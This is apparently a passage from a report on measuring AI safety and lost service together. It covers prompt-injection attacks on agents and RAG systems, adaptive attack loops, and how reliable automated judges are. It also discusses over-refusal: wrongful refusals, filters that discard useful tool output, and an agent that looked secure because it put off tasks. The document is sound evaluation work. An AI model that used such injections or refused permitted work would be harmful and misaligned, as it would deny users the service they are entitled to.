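The last two questions make the rule account for the harm of a wrongful refusal. The framework can also separate requests that look alike. For example, one user asks how to make a program start automatically on a Windows computer, and another asks how to do the same on a piece of network equipment. Three existing attack classifications do not distinguish the two requests. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky, easier and more common among legitimate users, so a policy could allow it and refuse the other.

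A rule like this would ignore statements of authorisation, so it could help the student defenders, whose statements didn't reliably reduce refusals. But it wouldn't necessarily reduce refusals overall. A system that applied it to the password search might well refuse both versions, including the one from an auditor with permission.

The framework is also still a proposal for writing policies. Linder and colleagues had experts rate requests by hand, and the experts sometimes disagreed. The researchers don't report how many harmful answers or wrongful refusals a system following the framework would produce. Because the framework evaluates each request separately, an attacker can divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. A system that tracks the whole conversation has a better chance of catching this, but one suspicious-looking request may then make it more likely to refuse every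 legitimate one that follows.

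## How to measure harmful answers and lost service together

The flip point between two systems depends on how often each one answers harmful requests and refuses legitimate ones. Both can change once somebody attacks the system, so a full test sends a fixed set of harmful requests and a fixed set of legitimate ones, each with and without an attack. This gives four rates:

| | Without an attack | With an attack |
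|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests** | Share answered | Share answered |
| **Legitimate requests** | Share refused (the wrongful refusal rate) | Share refused |

Lower is better in every cell. The attacks usually differ between the rows, because one attacker wants a harmful answer and the other wants to prevent a useful one. The question sets have to stay the same between tests, or a change in the questions could look like a change in the system.

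### Counting the answers that an attack removes

The induced refusal rate comes from the bottom row, but a tester can't calculate it from the two percentages there. It requires the result for each request. Let L be the set of legitimate requests. For each request x, let b(x) be 1 if the system answers it without the attack and 0 if it doesn't, and let r(x) be 1 if the system refuses it with the attack and 0 if it doesn't. Then

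induced refusal rate = (sum of b(x) × r(x) over every x in L) / (sum of b(x) over every x in L)

Requests that the system never answered drop out of both sums. This makes sense for measuring an attack's strength, since an attacker can't take away an answer that the user wasn't getting. But leaving them out can change which model looks worse. The table uses Shafran and colleagues' results for questions about Wikipedia articles, with blockers designed to produce the reply "not enough information". The last two rows are calculated from their figures.

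| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100 | 100 |
| Not answered even without a blocker | 41 | 17 |
| Induced refusal rate among the rest | 69% | 60% |
| Answers lost to blockers | About 41 | About 50 |
| Total unanswered, if the 41 and 17 stay unanswered | About 82 | About 67 |

Llama-3.1 has the higher induced refusal rate, but Llama-2 lost more answers because it answered more requests without the attack. A user under attack would still have got fewer answers from Llama-3.1. A tester should therefore publish the number of dropped requests next to the induced refusal rate. For a system that refuses everything, the rate is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

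Some of the apparent losses may be due to chance, since a model can answer a question once and refuse it the next time. Running the unattacked set twice shows how often this happens. Tests of RAG systems also need a placebo, a planted document with no attack in it. When Shafran and colleagues planted a document that contained only the user's question, Llama-2-7B stopped answering 17 to 20 percent of questions, up to twice as many as when the system fetched one document fewer. Vicuna-7B lost none, so the tester has to run the placebo on each model.

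### AgentDojo's "utility under attack"

Tests of AI agents already include a measure of lost service. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated an office, a chat workspace, a bank and a travel agency, where an agent does chores such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. Some of the emails, files and web pages that it reads contain an attacker's instructions. The first version had 97 user tasks, which the researchers combined with attackers' goals to make 629 attacked cases. They report three figures:

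- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest treating utility under attack as a form of robustness to denial of service. Most of the models they tested lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility when the attacker's text was present.

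The three figures roughly cover three of the four cells in the table of rates. The missing cell is harmful requests without an attack, because AgentDojo's users never make harmful requests. Utility is also an imperfect measure of refusals, since an agent may fail because a task is too hard. The attackers want to hijack the agent, and any work they stop is a by-product, so someone who set out to stop the work could probably do more damage. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) does include blocking normal operation and ending a task early among its attack objectives.

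Subtracting utility under attack from benign utility can also mislead, because the two figures may weight tasks differently. In the Inspect Evals version of *AgentDojo*, from the UK AI Security Institute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a benign utility of 83.3 percent and a utility under attack of 71.9 percent. Email and calendar tasks make up 42 percent of the user tasks in this version. If each task is paired with every attacker goal in its group, as in the original *AgentDojo*, they make up 59 percent of the attacked cases. Part of the 11-point gap could therefore reflect how well the model handles email and calendar tasks. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence for agents, avoids this problem by running each task as many times without an attack as with one.

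Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, made the legitimate work harder. Their 60 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it goes along, and the pages it reads contain helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. A defence can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it finds. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, attack | Attacker's goal achieved |
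|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, so it can't handle tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds. AgentDyn consists entirely of such tasks, and CaMeL got a perfect security score on it only because it completed none of them. This benchmark is close to a worst case for CaMeL's design, which kept much more of its usefulness on the original AgentDojo.

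The result for PromptGuard2, a classifier from Meta, matters more for availability. Without an attack, the classifier did not seem to reduce the agent's usefulness. Under the same attack, the agent completed only about a fifth of its tasks with the classifier, but more than half with no defence. When the classifier detects an injected instruction in what a tool returns, it discards the entire output, including the information the user needs. Most of the lost work was therefore due to the defence, and an outsider could cause that loss just by planting text that the classifier recognises. Measuring usefulness only without attacks would not have revealed this loss.

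Li, Wen and colleagues highlighted older models because developers have probably trained newer ones to resist this well-known attack. The percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but a filter that discards useful data will do so regardless of which model it protects.

### Settling which requests are legitimate

The tester should decide which requests are legitimate before seeing any replies, because a well-worded refusal can make a harmless request seem dubious. The decision must follow the service's stated policy on the day of the test, plus a written ruling for each kind of case the policy leaves open. Two people can then sort the requests independently. Any they still can't settle belong in a separate dual-use group with its own refusal rate.

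The test requests themselves are worth checking. Two reviewers checked 100 pilot cases for *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of whether models help people get around unjust or absurd rules. They looked for faults such as an unrealistic scenario, and each reviewer passed only about five in six cases.

Each harmful request should also be paired with a legitimate one on the same subject and in similar words. One might ask how to get into a former partner's email account, and the other how to get back into one's own. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the subject. Testing it on unrelated legitimate requests, such as recipes and arithmetic, would not reveal this problem. But matched pairs are harder than everyday requests, so they overstate how often ordinary users are refused. Estimating that rate requires a separate sample from real use, like the defensive coding sessions on which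 Anthropic checked its filters.

### Describing the attacker

A refusal rate under attack means little unless the tester also publishes what the attacker could do:

- where they could put text, and how much of it;
- what they knew about the model, its filters and the user's request;
- what they could see of the results, and how many attempts they had.

Small differences in an attack's text can change the result a lot. In one AgentDojo experiment, an attack on GPT-4o succeeded 45.8 percent of the time when it addressed the agent as "the model". Using the correct names of the model and the user raised this to 47.7 percent, but calling the model Claude cut it to 23.7 percent. Where the text appears also matters. AgentDojo sometimes puts the attacker's words in the main text of an innocent person's website, which few outsiders could do. AgentDyn restricts them to places such as an advertising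 banner, which anyone could buy.

The description should also include the system's settings. Shafran and colleagues blocked 72 percent of Vicuna-7B's answers when the system fetched three documents per question, but 26 percent when it fetched ten.

The attacker must also be able to adapt. A defence can learn to recognise a fixed set of attacks without being much harder to defeat. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, replaced the fixed attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn with a loop:

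1. A language model looks at the attacks tried so far and how often each one worked, and guesses what kind of defence it faces.
2. It writes a new attack.
3. The software tries the new attack on the defended agent across several user tasks and adds the result to the list.

A classifier called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but attacks revised in a loop succeeded 28 percent of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found an even larger effect with human attackers. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes a team that developed new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and then tried them on others. The strongest new attack worked 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing one.

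These attackers wanted to hijack an agent, but a tester could use the same loop to cause refusals by counting unanswered requests as successes. Ma and colleagues note that the loop can pursue any goal an attacker can express as text. The attacker would still need to see whether an attempt had worked. That may take an account on the system if the goal is to suppress an answer, whereas an attacker who diverts a payment can see the money arrive.

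### Judging the replies

Testers need more than two labels for replies to legitimate requests. A workable set is:

- a useful answer;
- a refusal, with a note of whether it came from the model, a guard model or the application;
- a soft failure;
- a request for clarification;
- a technical failure, such as a timeout or an overloaded server.

Only refusals count towards the refusal rates, but the tester should publish the other failures beside them. To measure soft failures, the tester has to judge how useful the answers are, using a measure such as the Answer Utility Score that Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues used.

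Counting a server error as a refusal can invalidate a study's results. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models attack a deliberately insecure computer 100 times each. An early draft reported a 42 percent refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4, but when Erdem checked the logs, all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, since an uptime figure may count a filter's refusal as a successful request.

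The test also needs a deadline for answers, because measuring accuracy alone can miss a denial-of-service attack. *OTora* (2026) describes such an attack on the reasoning of AI agents. In its shopping test, GPT-3.5 chose correctly 92 percent of the time without the attack and 94 percent with it.

Written rules help with borderline replies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counted a warning followed by the requested content as compliance, and a request for missing information as ambiguous. Even people find such replies hard to classify. In the study by Khorramrouz and Levy, two annotators agreed on about 97 percent of refusals but only 49 percent of partial refusals.

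Automated judges have much the same strengths and weaknesses. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), researchers compared a language model's labels with human ones and found that it had correctly identified whether the model complied in 95 of 100 replies. When such judges are wrong, they tend to see too little compliance:

- In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a person and the automated judges disagreed on 8 of 89 replies. In seven of those, the judges saw a refusal or partial refusal where the person saw compliance.
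- In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), most disagreements were over replies that the judge considered evasive and people considered compliant.
- In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier labelled some replies as refusals although they offered partial help or asked for clarification, and people were divided about them.

This bias would make a system look too strict on legitimate requests and too safe on harmful ones.

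An accuracy of 95 percent sounds good, but it is far too low for measuring rare refusals. Suppose that a judge recognises 95 percent of refusals and mistakes 5 percent of answers for refusals. If the true wrongful refusal rate is 1 percent, the judge will report

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9 percent

That is almost six times the true rate, and five in six of the reported refusals would be answers. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them:

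true rate = (reported rate − share of answers mistaken for refusals) / (share of refusals recognised − share of answers mistaken for refusals)

Here that gives (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 1 percent. But a small error in the 5 percent figure would make the result useless. With 1,000 requests, it is safer to have people read all 59 or so replies that the judge marked as refusals, along with a random sample of the others.

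Judges can also label the same example differently when they repeat the judgement. For *CompOrca* (2026), researchers had an automated judge label each of about 4.2 million training examples five times. It marked roughly 54,000 as noncompliant every time and another 168,000 only some of the time. Repeating the judgement and sending examples with mixed labels to a person would catch many of these cases.

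Attacks make judging harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges of harmfulness with human labels on 6,642 replies that models had given under attack. The judges did little better than guessing, and their accuracy depended on the model and the attack. These were unusually hard cases, since the researchers had kept only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the same error rate can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use. A tester should still check the judge separately on replies given with and without an attack. Adding more judges doesn't replace this check, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

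For agents, the tester may not need a language model as judge. AgentDojo uses ordinary programs to check whether the right email was sent or the right bill was paid, partly because an attack that fools the agent could also fool a judge model. Programs can seldom check prose answers this way, but a tester can reduce the risk of the judge being fooled by giving it only the question, the reply and an accepted answer, without the planted document.

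### Comparing two models

Suppose that a company has tested two models and got these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1% | 3% |
| Legitimate requests refused without an attack | 2% | 1% |
| Legitimate requests refused with an attack | 60% | 5% |

To keep the arithmetic short, the top row combines harmful requests with and without an attack, in the proportions that the company expects. A ranking by harmful answers would put Model A first. Now suppose that attackers try to block 1 percent of the legitimate requests. The share of legitimate requests that each model serves is

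Model A: 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 97.42 percent

Model B: 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 98.96 percent

If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 legitimate ones:

| Out of a million requests | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10 | 30 | 20 fewer with A |
| Legitimate requests refused | About 25,774 | About 10,390 | About 15,385 more with A |

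Dividing 15,385 by 20 gives a flip point of about 770. Model A is preferable only if a harmful answer is more than about 770 times as bad as a refusal. That could easily be true for a service that handles questions about dangerous pathogens, but it is less likely for one that recommends films.

The flip point also depends on how many requests attackers target, which a company can rarely predict. It would be about 500 with no attacks and about 3,200 with attacks on 10 percent of legitimate requests. A company that tested only without attacks would underestimate how much service users lose with Model A, and the error would grow with the number of attackers. If the attackers chose the most valuable requests, the flip point would be higher than 3,200.

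### How many requests to send

A model can refuse no legitimate requests in a test and still have a true refusal rate above zero. If it refuses a share p of legitimate requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no refusals in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 1 percent. A tester who sees none in 300 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper limit after n trials with no refusals is 3/n.

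Published tables don't always show how uncertain a rate of zero is. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports AgentDojo results for three versions of a small Llama model. It gives uncertainty ranges for two of the attack success rates, 4.24 and 0.91 percent, but not for the third, which is 0.00 percent. All the percentages in the table are consistent with a total of 330 cases. With no successful attacks in 330 cases, the true rate could still be about 0.9 percent, the same as the rate measured for the next-best version.

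The number of requests a tester needs depends on the size of the difference between models. A tester would need about 2,300 separate requests per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one wrongly refuses 2 percent of requests and another 1 percent. A few dozen would be enough to distinguish 60 percent from 5 percent. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the budget on ordinary legitimate requests, where the rates are low, and to use a smaller set for expensive adaptive attacks.

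These figures hold only if the trials are independent. Sending 30 requests ten times each gives 300 trials but much less information than 300 different requests, because a model that answers a question once will probably answer it again. Agent tests that combine a few user tasks with many attacker goals have the same problem.

Published margins of error may be narrower than the usual 95 percent range. The "±3.8" that Inspect Evals gives for Claude's benign utility matches one standard error for 96 tasks. A 95 percent range would be about twice as wide, from roughly 76 to 91 percent.

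### What a refusal rate leaves out

Two systems with the same refusal rate can harm their users differently. A rate of 5 percent might mean that every user loses one answer in 20, or that one user in 20 can't use the service at all. A tester can distinguish these cases by counting affected users as well as refused requests.

The tester should also measure how long each refusal lasts by repeating the request after a minute, in different words, in a new conversation and on the next day. Repetition helps an attacker who wants a harmful result, because one success may be enough. When CAISI tried each of five hijacking attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. But an attacker who wants to deny the user an answer may fail if the user asks again. Researchers who publish refusal counts therefore need to state which attempt the counts cover. In the study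 by Erdem, no refusals survived across 400 runs, but the software answered any early refusal by restating that the test was authorised, so the result covers only refusals that persist after a reminder.

A user who knows that something has gone wrong can complain or look elsewhere. To measure whether users can tell, a tester could show people the replies and ask whether each one looks like a full answer, a proper refusal or a malfunction. People would probably often misclassify soft failures.

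The value of the missing answer is hardest to measure, but even a rough grading is better than treating every request alike. Hospital staff could mark the urgent questions before the test, and the tester could publish a separate refusal rate for those. CAISI makes a similar point about hijacking. Its 57 percent average covered both sending a harmless email and stealing a user's largest files for ransom, so a reader could learn little about the danger from the average alone.

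### Combined scores and new defences

Averaging safety and usefulness gives people the single number they like when choosing between products, but it can reward a system for failing to do its tasks. For the AgentDyn results on GPT-4o, one such score would average the percentage of tasks completed under attack and the percentage of attacks that failed. CaMeL, which completed no tasks, would score 50. PromptGuard2 would score 47, even though it completed about a fifth of the tasks under attack and most of them when there was no attack. An agent without any defence would beat both with 59, although attackers achieved their goals in more than a third of cases.

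Weighting the results by traffic, on the other hand, can hide a high refusal rate on attacked legitimate requests. Model A serves 97.42 percent of legitimate requests overall but refuses 60 percent of those that somebody attacks. A company can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each of the four rates. It might require, for example, that the model refuse no more than 10 percent of attacked legitimate requests, however well it does on the other three.

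A new defence should have to meet all four limits again, even if it is meant to improve only one rate. Shafran and colleagues tested StruQ, a method of training models to ignore instructions inside documents, against blockers meant to cause a refusal on safety grounds. They used 20 questions that Mistral-7B had answered. With StruQ, the success rate of blockers that contained a direct instruction fell from 70 to 25 percent, but the success rate of search-based blockers, which contain no instruction, rose from 25 to 65 percent. A developer who had retested only the blockers with instructions would have thought the system much safer from blockers. Another method, SecAlign, reduced both rates, to 5 and 15 percent, though it may also make a model ignore instructions that it ought to follow.

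Changing an agent's standing instructions calls for the same full retest. In the experiments for *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out none of the attackers' goals under its default instructions. The records showed that it often put off financial tasks whose details were unclear, so some of that apparent security was inaction. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. This made the test of the defence fairer, but a bank that gave its own agent the same instruction would need to check whether the agent had also started making unwanted payments.
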